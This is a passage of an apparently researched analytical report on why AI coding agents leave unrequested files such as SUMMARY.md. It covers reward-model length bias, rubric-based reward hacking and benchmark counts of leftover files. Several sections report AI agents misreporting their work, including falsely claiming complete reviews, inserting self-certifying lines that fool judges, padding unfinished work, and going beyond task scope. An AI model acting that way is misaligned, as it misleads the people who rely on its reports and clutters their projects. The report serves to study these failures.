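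OpenAI also publishes a broader statement of how its models should behave, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) includes controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. In a later explanation of the document, OpenAI writes that agents should fill in details on their own when instructions are incomplete, while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". It isn't obvious how this applies to an unrequested SUMMARY.md. An agent could see the file as a detail the user left open or as a side effect, and OpenAI probably had more harmful side effects in mind.

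Anthropic is more specific in a system prompt it suggests for Fable 5.1. The user's request, or a plan the user has approved, sets the scope, and the model shouldn't "quietly narrow, widen, or swap it". At the end of the work, the model can suggest cleanup or documentation that the task didn't call for. So the invoicing agent could offer to write a "Date handling" section for the README but shouldn't add one unasked. Developers choose whether to include this prompt, so it doesn't show how the model behaves without it.

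### How far to trust the makers

Neither company publishes how often its models create unrequested files. Anthropic uses words like "sometimes", "occasionally" and "often", and it says Opus 5's files are longer than those of earlier models without giving lengths. The wording is also a poor way to rank models. Anthropic describes the extra files of Opus 4.5 more bluntly than those of Sonnet 4.5, but forum users complained mostly about Sonnet, and Sonnet had a slightly higher rate of unrequested changes in the Meta data.

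The companies also have an interest in making their models look good, so their admissions are fairly credible, and more so than their reassurances. The two most reassuring results both come from internal tests whose tasks and scores Anthropic hasn't published. One is that Anthropic could cut most of Claude Code's system prompt without measurable loss, and the other is that a paragraph of instructions substantially reduces Fable 5.1's extras. On the other hand, both companies charge developers by the token, so following their advice to write fewer and shorter files would reduce what their customers spend.

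## Theoretical reasons why training could favour visible work

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough about its training to show why its agents write files nobody asked for. Theory can narrow down which kinds of training would reward this behaviour. The best developed argument starts from the fact that raters usually see only part of an agent's work.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches under that condition. It gives the real example of ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read, and notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on those ratings.

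### What the rater doesn't see

In their model, each run of the agent has a true value $G$ to the person it works for. The rater sees some of the run, such as a log, guesses at the rest and arrives at an apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it ends up training the agent to maximise apparent value. The rater can be wrong in either direction:

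$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the rater overrates a run, and $E^-$ the amount by which the rater underrates it. A policy, written $\pi$, is a way of behaving that produces many runs. Averaging over these runs gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, the average true value $J(\pi)$, and the average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

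A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, if the rater overrates it more and it also looks better:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if the rater underrates it less but it is actually worse:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

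Giving someone better information can count as a failure when it takes up time needed for something else. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The adviser learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

Their theorem compares a policy that maximises apparent value but not true value with one that maximises true value but not apparent value. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple bookkeeping. For any policy,

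$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger for it, and the right side must be too. The rater therefore overrates it more or underrates it less. Overrating it more when it also looks better is called deceptive inflation, and underrating it less when its true value is also lower is called overjustification.

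The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, training that finds the optimum, and a rater who applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the expected value of each run. Lang and colleagues admit that no human rates like this, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. A more important limit here is that the theorem gives no estimate of the distortion's size, which could be large or too small to matter.

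### The installation example

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an agent that has installed the programming language Python and can now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. With a "verbose" option it logs successes too, but the user would rather not read the long log. The agent can also skip NumPy, which produces the same log as installing it successfully without the "verbose" option.

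In their calculations, a successful installation earns 5 points and a failed one loses 1. In the version they simulated, the long log takes off another point and the installation works half the time. The table shows how each choice looks to a sceptical rater, who thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time, and to a trusting rater, who puts the chance at 90%.

| What the agent does | True value | As a sceptical rater sees it | As a trusting rater sees it |
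|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy, default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Training on the sceptic's ratings favours the verbose log, which is overjustification, while training on the trusting rater's ratings favours skipping the job, which is deceptive inflation. The switch happens where the rater thinks silence has a 30% chance of meaning success. Skipping also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the rater no longer underrates anything, but that definition is looser than the idea of accepting a worse result to show good work. No rater's ratings favour the quiet installation, which is really the best choice, because skipping always looks better.

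A rater's suspicion can also lead an agent to do work it should have skipped. In another of their examples, an agent can hide error messages, and the last installation step is so unlikely to succeed that the agent should stop before it. But if the agent stops, the log has no entry for that step, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent hid a failure. Training then favours attempting the step, because a visible error looks better to the rater than a missing entry.

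The researchers checked these examples by fitting reward models to a simulated rater's choices, and the trained agents mostly switched behaviour where the theory predicted. When the researchers built the rater's beliefs into the training procedure, the agent chose the quiet NumPy installation with both raters, but nobody knows a real rater's beliefs that precisely. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests that in some cases it is simpler to give the reward model only what the rater saw, so that it doesn't link the rating to anything the rater didn't see.

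### From a verbose log to SUMMARY.md

In the invoicing case, SUMMARY.md plays the role of the verbose log. The agent fixed the due dates and checked them, but a rater who sees only two changed lines might doubt that it checked them. A page describing the checks raises the rating but gives the user more to read.

The comparison works only with a sceptical rater, because a trusting one would push training towards doing less work. It is also weak because the installer writes the NumPy log, whereas the agent writes SUMMARY.md itself and could describe checks it never ran. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out the problem of an AI system reporting the results of its own actions. The theory also doesn't explain why the report should be a file, since the same text in the closing chat message would reassure a rater just as well, unless the rater looks only at the project folder.

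The evidence is better for the other failure, deceptive inflation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files small enough to fit in the context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final message and saved report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Training on a trusting rater's scores would produce this pattern of overclaiming, but the experiment tested finished models and can't show how they came to behave that way.

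Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher's account of working mainly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reports that when the agents left a large task unfinished, their output often contained a long, uninformative list of everything they had done, sometimes with checkmarks. The author calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

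If that is right, this kind of padding should be rare on tasks that are easy to check. The forum complaint about several Markdown files after a two-line change doesn't fit that prediction, unless the model learned the habit on harder tasks and carried it over to easy ones.

### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The paper opens with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests didn't cover.

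Their first formal result is about a homeowner and a building contractor. The contractor spends attention $t_1$ on things the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and $t_2$ on things the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time. The contractor's cost depends only on the total, $t_1 + t_2$. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes it worthwhile for the contractor to move all attention to the measurable things. Because the job is worthless to the homeowner if $t_1$ is zero, the best contract is a fixed wage without a bonus.

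Applied to agents, the argument is that rewarding documentation, which raters can see, draws effort away from checking unusual cases, which they mostly can't see. But this depends on the tasks competing for tokens and room in the context window, and on a short job an agent has plenty of both. The invoicing agent can finish the fix properly and then write SUMMARY.md. The tasks may also help each other. For example, writing up a fix might lead an agent to notice a case it had missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measurable task makes more sense when tasks help each other in this way. So the multitask argument gives a reason to expect neglected work on long tasks, where tokens and context run short, but it is much weaker for short ones.

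The fixed wage isn't much use in training either, since a model that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. The paper's other remedy applies better to training. If an employer can't measure the work that matters, it can restrict the activities that compete with that work, and a complete ban is often easier to enforce than a limit. Many offices forbid personal phone calls for this reason. Claude Code's old rule against unrequested planning documents was a similar ban.

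### A toy calculation

Training can favour extra files even if the rater sees everything and the files take no effort away from the fix. The rater only has to reward useful documentation and ignore useless documentation.

Suppose that documentation is worth 0.2 to users who want it, and that the rater adds 0.2 to the score in those cases. Otherwise the rater subtracts nothing, although the unwanted file costs the user 0.05 in reading and deleting. If $q$ is the chance that the user wants the file, writing it changes the two totals by

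$$\text{training reward: } 0.2q \qquad\qquad \text{value to the user: } 0.2q - 0.05(1-q)$$

Writing the file raises the average training reward whenever $q$ is above zero, but it benefits the user on average only when $q$ is above 0.05/0.25, or 20%. When $q$ is 10%, writing the file raises the reward by an average of 0.02 and leaves the user worse off by an average of 0.025.

This effect would be hard to notice in the ratings. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the version with the file would win only about 50.5% of comparisons at that 10% chance. A small penalty wouldn't correct it. If the rater subtracted 0.02 for an unwanted file, adding a file would still raise the expected score whenever the chance that it was wanted exceeded about 9%. The rater's threshold matches the user's only when the penalty equals the full burden of an unwanted file on the user.

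The calculation also implies that the reward should mislead the model into writing unneeded files mainly when the request leaves open whether the user wants one, as the invoicing developer's did. If the model can tell that the user doesn't want a file, writing one earns nothing extra, and even a slight preference for brevity would prevent it. Experiments on what real raters and AI judges reward can test whether they overlook unneeded text in this way.

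### Rival causes and how to tell them apart

Other causes could produce the same files even if training did not reward visible work, and several could operate at once. Each leads to at least one prediction that the others don't.

| Possible cause | Distinguishing prediction | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Display to a grader | More files when the grader can see them | Only for coding style and honesty |
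| Tests that ignore leftovers | A small training penalty per leftover file removes them, with no loss in tests passed | No published test found |
| Notes as memory | More notes as the context window fills, on the same task | No published test found |
| Imitation of documented projects | The habit is there before any reinforcement learning | No published test found |
| Standing instructions to be thorough | Files come and go with the instruction, in the same model and harness | Partly, by comparing harnesses |

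Test-based reward is a better explanation of why a habit persists than of why it starts. A script like test_fix.py can help an agent find its own mistakes and pass more tests, so training may favour writing one. It doesn't favour deleting it afterwards. If the developer also penalises length, training slightly discourages deletion, because it takes another tool call. This account therefore predicts leftover scripts more than Markdown summaries, which don't help to pass any test. It fits the forum's complaints from August 2025 better than those from October.

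Training for long tasks could make notes useful as memory. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a dedicated directory that persists between conversations. Letta (2025), a company that makes memory software for agents, wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to understand its context limits and use such a tool. This is weak evidence because Letta didn't do the training.

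A fair test of the memory account has to hold the task constant. Agents write closing reports at the end of a job, when the context window of a long job is fuller, so reports and fuller windows would occur together even if memory played no part. A researcher could fill the window with irrelevant text before the task begins and count the notes. A researcher could also provide the memory directory. The agent should then write files meant as memory there, but keep putting files that serve as display where a grader would look.

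The simplest candidate explanation is imitation. Language models first learn by predicting text, including much public code, and well-kept public projects have READMEs, changelogs and guides. A model that only continues this pattern should write files with conventional names in conventional places, and write more of them in projects that already have many. This fits the case of the forum user whose one heavily documented repository kept getting more documentation. It fits names like FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md less well, since they sound like titles of reports to a client.

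Standing instructions are the easiest cause to test because testing them doesn't require retraining a model. The closest published comparison is by Do and colleagues, who ran the same models in different harnesses. On code-writing tasks, the open model Qwen-Coder-30B left unrequested files in 10.33% of samples under the OpenHands harness and in none under smolagents. But on file-management tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash left more under smolagents (5.5%) than under OpenHands (2%). The harness therefore matters, but not in a consistent direction. Harnesses also differ in their tools, so these results don't isolate the effect of instructions. Do and colleagues doubt that wording is the main problem, arguing that better prompts wouldn't fix the misbehaviour they measured and that developers should change the tools. Their remedy combines new tools with written guidelines, so its success doesn't show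 which of the two made the difference.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could test the display account. The method trains two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, which make opposite claims about what the model's grader rewards. Any difference in the copies' behaviour afterwards shows how far the model follows its beliefs about the grader. The paper applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training.

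In one task, the model could either keep a promise to be honest or break it to complete the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences about details such as quotation marks more than early versions did, on average.

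These results make the display account more plausible because they show reinforcement learning making a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader rewards. The coding features in the experiment were all matters of style within the code, not extra files. Researchers could test extra files by repeating the experiment with documents claiming that the grader counts Markdown files or deletes them unread.

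But a null result there wouldn't rule out training as the cause. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can behave in ways that earn high reward without representing the grader at all. If writing SUMMARY.md is such a habit, it won't change with the model's beliefs. To detect training's effect in that case, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, letting the grader see leftover files from one copy and removing them before grading the other. No published study found so far has done this.

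## Experiments on what human raters and AI judges reward

Researchers have mostly tested raters on chat replies and short pieces of code, not on projects with extra files. In these tests, reward models and AI judges often score longer answers higher. There is less evidence about people, but developers choosing between coding answers seem to prefer less explanation than there is in the answers AI judges score highly.

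### Length in early RLHF

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three public preference datasets: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD). Answers got longer in all three cases.

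They then sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any improvement unrelated to length should have raised rewards within the bands. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain occurred within them.

In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

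The reward is highest when the length of the answer $y$ is the target length $L$. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the reward model | Wins with length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
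| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Language models imitating human raters picked the winners, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour length. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave longer text than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of the time. The researchers guess that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model stops the trained model from padding, so it has to become more descriptive.

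They trace the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data had only a slight bias towards longer answers, yet on WebGPT the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. So a slight bias in the ratings can become a strong one in the reward, which is worse than what was assumed in the toy calculation about documentation.

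Attempts to reduce length during training had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in quality, according to the simulated raters. An explicit length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets.

Public model comparisons also needed a correction for length. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites one from 2024, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, subtitled "a simple debiasing of automatic evaluators". Such a correction can add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in style, such as the number of headings or lists, and then compare models as if those differences were zero. This makes a ranking fairer but doesn't change the reward a developer uses in training. It would also miss an unrequested SUMMARY.md if it measured only the chat reply.

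### What AI judges like in code

With code, the direction of the bias depends on the task. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 500 real choices that people made between two AI outputs in each of three settings: autocompletion, chat and requested edits. The researchers asked 13 judge models to choose between the same outputs, and used a language model to compare each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the people's choices and another to each judge's, to see which criteria a judge weights more heavily than people do.

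In chat, AI judges preferred longer explanations of the code and people preferred shorter ones. In edits, judges mostly looked at whether the output made the requested change correctly and changed little else, while people cared more about clear, readable code. A judge that treats the invoicing fix as an edit might therefore penalize SUMMARY.md as excess, while one that treats it as a chat answer might reward the explanation. An agent's work has features of both, and the study included no agent runs.

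The judges were also poor at predicting people's choices. The best ones did only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance, and many changed their choice when the two outputs swapped places. People also disagree with each other. On a small shared sample of chat answers, the annotators' majority choice matched the original user's 70% of the time.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases* leaves open whether the longer explanations had some value that the judges noticed and the users didn't. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) avoids that problem by testing a change that adds no information. When the researchers replaced variable names in Python code with random strings of two or more characters, AI judges rated the code more favourably, whether or not it was correct, and longer strings strengthened the effect. This is better evidence of a bias towards superficial features, though lengthening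 a variable name is very different from adding a document.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects AI judges' verdicts on code, defines bias as a systematic shift caused by irrelevant cues. By that definition, a preference for work that includes a SUMMARY.md file is a bias only if the file is useless to the person who requested the work. An experiment on extra files therefore has to establish what that person wanted.

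### Rubrics that reward what is there

A rubric ought to make a judge more careful, since it has to check specific points. It can also give the model a list of things to add. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics as the reward. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is

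$$R = \frac{\text{weight of wanted features present} + \text{weight of unwanted features absent}}{\text{total weight}}$$

They then asked three strong models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare the trained medical model with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

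The judges without a rubric were AI models too, and they didn't favour the longer answers, so the push towards more text seems to come from the rubric in this case. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness that the judge had to check or the absence of something unwanted. They point out that listing what an answer should contain is easy, while listing every way it could be bloated or misleading is much harder. Their evidence is correlational, because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics and retrain.

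A weak judge also more often credits criteria that stronger judges reject. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in the medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three strong judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on the invoicing bug with a rubric that gives 5 points for correct due dates, 3 for passing the existing tests and 2 for explaining the fix. An agent that fixes the bug without explaining it scores 0.8. If it explains the fix, it scores 1.0, whether the explanation is in the chat or in SUMMARY.md. If the developer adds 1 point for leaving no unrequested files, the unexplained fix scores 9/11 (0.82), the fix with SUMMARY.md scores 10/11 (0.91) and the fix explained in the chat scores 11/11 (1.0). The extra point favours the chat over the file, but only if the judge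 reads the chat as well as the files. If the judge sees only the project folder, the agent still scores higher by writing SUMMARY.md than by not explaining the fix.

Researchers do write negative criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends including common "pitfalls" in every rubric. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which grades real runs of coding agents, lists scope creep and file management errors as faults. A coding rubric therefore doesn't necessarily have the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine and science. Nobody outside the big AI companies knows how those companies weight their coding rubrics.

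### Text that vouches for the work

SUMMARY.md doesn't just add length. It also tells the grader that the work is finished and checked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats "self-certification" of this kind as one of several biases in a judge's score:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

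Training can raise the score by raising either of the first two terms. He and colleagues saw this when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. Early on, the model added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores. The researchers fine-tuned a better judge and added two criteria, one requiring a clean response without "weird artifacts" such as long self-evaluations and one requiring a complete answer that doesn't break off. They report that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the lines came back when they removed them.

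Other training runs have the same problem. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes searching answers for phrases that claim correctness, then having another model regrade those answers under instructions not to give credit for the claim alone. It also mentions that, as a side effect of generous grading, all eight of one trained model's answers to the same question got full marks in 41.2% of cases. A common training method compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so in those cases the model learns nothing from the rubric, and any other part of the reward determines which answers are favored.

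This matters for easy coding tasks. If all eight attempts at the invoicing bug pass the tests, a bonus for a tidy write-up, however small, is the only difference in reward the model can learn from. A tiny length penalty would be just as effective at teaching it to write less.

These claims of success all appeared in answers, though, so the researchers did not have to address files when they removed the incentive. A judge that no longer rewards "this is a perfect response" may still reward a page of test results, particularly if some of them are real.

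### What developers report from training

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a model from the Chinese company Moonshot used rubrics to compare its own answers to open-ended requests. The rules ban opening compliments such as "Good question!" and any sentence explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. Moonshot also set a token limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it.

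Moonshot used these rubrics to train the model on general conversation, and unit tests to train it on software tasks. If the rule against justification were applied to files, it would remove a good part of SUMMARY.md but leave a plain description of the fix. Moonshot also acknowledges in the report that the model may sound more certain than it should because the rules discourage hedging. A coding agent trained this way might stop calling its fix excellent, but it might also stop mentioning what it hadn't checked.

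Cursor trained the first version of its Composer model to avoid unnecessary responses and claims made without evidence. While training Composer 2, the company noticed that the model had started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct behaviour like this. Of these reports, this one is closest to the invoicing case, because the unwanted text ended up in the user's project. Cursor doesn't explain why it happened, but a penalty on other kinds of text may have pushed the reasoning into the comments.

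Composer 2's training also included a length penalty that rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the tokens the model uses for thinking, tool calls and messages with the number of calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Extra work adds to the penalty at a rate of $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which shrinks as the run gets longer. The same SUMMARY.md therefore adds a larger penalty after a two-line fix than at the end of a day's work. This roughly matches the forum complaints, since users objected most to long files after small changes. However, Cursor's stated purpose was speed on easy requests, and it gives no figures for extra files.

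A penalty on the whole run may still be too imprecise. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that a single mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, and that the reward doesn't show the model where the mistake was. The company therefore inserted a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, looked at how the hint changed the model's next step, and trained the model to do the same without the hint. It used this method for coding style and communication, among other things. The method would suit unrequested files well because the mistake happens in one identifiable tool call.

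Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one round of this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. The model could in principle learn without a rubric not to write SUMMARY.md if users delete it, but users who ignore the file teach the model to keep writing it.

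The same post describes how this can go too far. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model got no penalty for code it hadn't written, and it learned to ask clarifying questions before risky edits. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed the reward. Penalising extra files would probably cause a similar problem with files that users do want.

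### An anecdote about GPT-5

The only account of a judge rewarding the files themselves is an anecdote from Cursor's forum. A user had GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 do the same task, then gave GPT-5 the output of git commands showing the changes and listing the changed files. GPT-5 judged its own work worse because Haiku had written documentation and it hadn't.

The result is striking, partly because GPT-5 judged against its own fix, but it is only one comparison, and the user didn't post the task, the prompt or the code. Haiku's fix may have been better in other ways, and GPT-5's stated reason may not be the real one. By default, `git diff` also leaves out the text of new, untracked files, while `git status` lists their names, so GPT-5 may have rewarded documentation it had never read.

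### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same patch with and without a summary file, so they don't show whether raters or judges prefer extra files. Their preference for longer answers makes this plausible, but a file is easier to overlook than a long reply, and a judge that dislikes unnecessary edits might count the file as a fault. Researchers could test this by showing raters several versions of each finished patch.

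| Version | What a higher score than the bare patch would suggest |
|---|---|
| Patch with an accurate SUMMARY.md | The rater rewards documentation |
| Patch with the same text in the chat | The rater rewards explanation, wherever it is |
| Patch with an irrelevant file of equal length | The rater rewards volume |
| Patch with a summary of checks that never ran | The rater rewards reassurance, true or not |

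Developers, reward models and AI judges would rate the same versions, with the order swapped in half the comparisons. The request should sometimes ask for documentation, sometimes rule it out and sometimes leave it unmentioned, since the toy calculation predicts problems mainly in the last case. Some patches should be wrong, to test whether a confident summary leads raters to accept a bad fix. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* already does something similar on a smaller scale, adding dummy functions to correct and incorrect programs.

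The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a summary file is worth 0.2 points to the rater, the version with the file should win about 55% of comparisons, and researchers would need roughly 800 independent comparisons for a good chance of detecting the difference. With the average advantage of 0.02 points from the toy calculation, they would need nearly 80,000. They could afford that many with AI judges but not with developers, so they could miss a bias in human raters that is still large enough to affect training.

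## Experiments that count the files agents add

Researchers can count leftover files without a rater by giving an agent a task, letting it finish, and comparing the resulting project with the original. Do and colleagues used this method in their benchmark SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, and several other studies from 2026 examined what agents leave in their bug fixes.

### The SWE-MISBEHAVIOR benchmark

The benchmark has 7,427 tasks of three types, from 115 public code repositories. In code generation, the agent completes a function whose body the researchers have removed. In file management, it deletes a file or moves a function into another file. In system interaction, it runs or tests a function that already exists. The requests average about 19 tokens, and the published examples contain no instructions about whether extra files are welcome.

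Do and colleagues tested three open-source harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B. They also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Each combination attempted the same 1,000 tasks, with 600 in code generation and 200 in each of the two other task families.

The File Create measure flags any run that ends with an unrequested new file. Running a program can also change a .txt file by accident, so the researchers checked these cases by hand to see whether the agent meant to write the file.

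A run gets one flag however many files it leaves, so a run that leaves five summaries counts the same as one that leaves a single script. The measure doesn't sort the files by kind, but the paper describes them as test and drafting scripts. The results are therefore better evidence about files like the invoicing agent's test_fix.py than about files like SUMMARY.md.

Leftover files were fairly rare in the first two families. Qwen-Coder under OpenHands had the highest rates, 10.33% in code generation and 6.5% in file management. In one run, it completed a function in a library for reading web feeds, then wrote and ran test_open_resource.py, which nobody had asked for. Claude Code left files in 4.67% of code generation runs and 2% of file management runs.

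When the task was to run or test a function, Claude Code's rate was 79%.

### The effect of the harness

The table shows how often each combination left an unrequested file on the run-or-test tasks and how often it failed the task. The paper doesn't split Claude Code's result into running and testing.

| Harness and model | Left a file when running | Left a file when testing | Both together | Failed the task |
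|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 1% | 81% | 41% | 11.5% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 26% | 14.5% | 45.5% |
| smolagents, Qwen-Coder | 2% | 9% | 5.5% | 66% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 4% | 38% | 21% | 31.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 15% | 14.5% | 50% |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder | 82% | 74% | 78% | 31.5% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 98% |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
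| Agno, Qwen-Coder | 9% | 65% | 37% | 83.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 79% | 0.5% |

The harness made a much bigger difference here than in the other two families. Qwen-Coder left files in 5.5% of runs under smolagents, 37% under Agno and 78% under OpenHands. GPT-5 left them in 2.5% of runs under Agno, 21% under OpenHands and 41% under smolagents, the harness with the lowest rate for Qwen-Coder.

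Some of the low rates come from agents that did very little. GPT-5 under Agno failed nearly every task, and an agent that never calls the function has less reason to write a script for it. Qwen-Coder under smolagents failed two thirds of its tasks. In one, it read the source code and described what the function would do instead of running it.

Failure doesn't fully explain the difference, though. GPT-5 left more files in the harnesses where it failed less, as expected if the difference depended only on how much work got done. But Qwen-Coder left far more files under Agno than under smolagents, even though it failed more often under Agno. The way each harness runs code may also matter. In smolagents, an agent writes Python that the harness executes directly, so it can call a function without saving a script first. That would fit the very low rates for running functions in smolagents.

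The failure rates are less reliable than the file counts. File Create only compares files, but the failure rates depend on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each log and judged whether the agent had done its task. Do and colleagues had three people label 200 runs and compared their majority verdicts with the model's. The verdicts matched in 72% of runs on whether the agent had done the task, and in 96.5% on whether it had read the right files. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for the first question and 0.85 for the second.

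For two other measures, unnecessary changes to the environment and excessive use of resources, raw agreement was above 92% but kappa was about zero. The researchers explain that these violations were rare in most tasks, so a judge could agree with people nearly every time by finding nothing wrong. Errors in judging success probably make the table's last column less accurate, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 98% and 11.5%.

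### Leftovers that the task arguably allowed

Someone who asks an agent to test a function may well want a test file, and the benchmark allows an isolated test set-up. In the paper's example of permitted behaviour, the agent writes test_elb.py and then deletes it. The researchers don't say whether they count a permitted test file that the agent leaves in place, but GPT-5's rate of 81% under smolagents suggests that they do.

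This affects most of the flagged runs. Each combination had 100 running tasks and 100 testing tasks. The nine combinations with separate results had 433 flagged runs, 318 of them (73%) on testing tasks. Many of these files would be within scope under the four questions used here, but a throwaway script that the agent used once and left behind would not be. The published results don't separate the two kinds of file.

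A request to run a function is much clearer, because the user wants the result and a leftover script serves no further purpose. Only 115 of the 900 tasks of this kind ended with such a file, and 82 of those came from Qwen-Coder under OpenHands. The other eight combinations of model and framework left a file in about 4% of these tasks.

Claude Code's rate is high even after allowing for this objection. It left files in 158 of its 200 runs, and at most 100 of those were testing tasks, so at least 58 of its 100 running tasks ended with an unrequested file. This fits one developer's complaint about Claude Code's temporary scripts. The researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 only in Claude Code, so the result can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

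### Written rules and purpose-built tools

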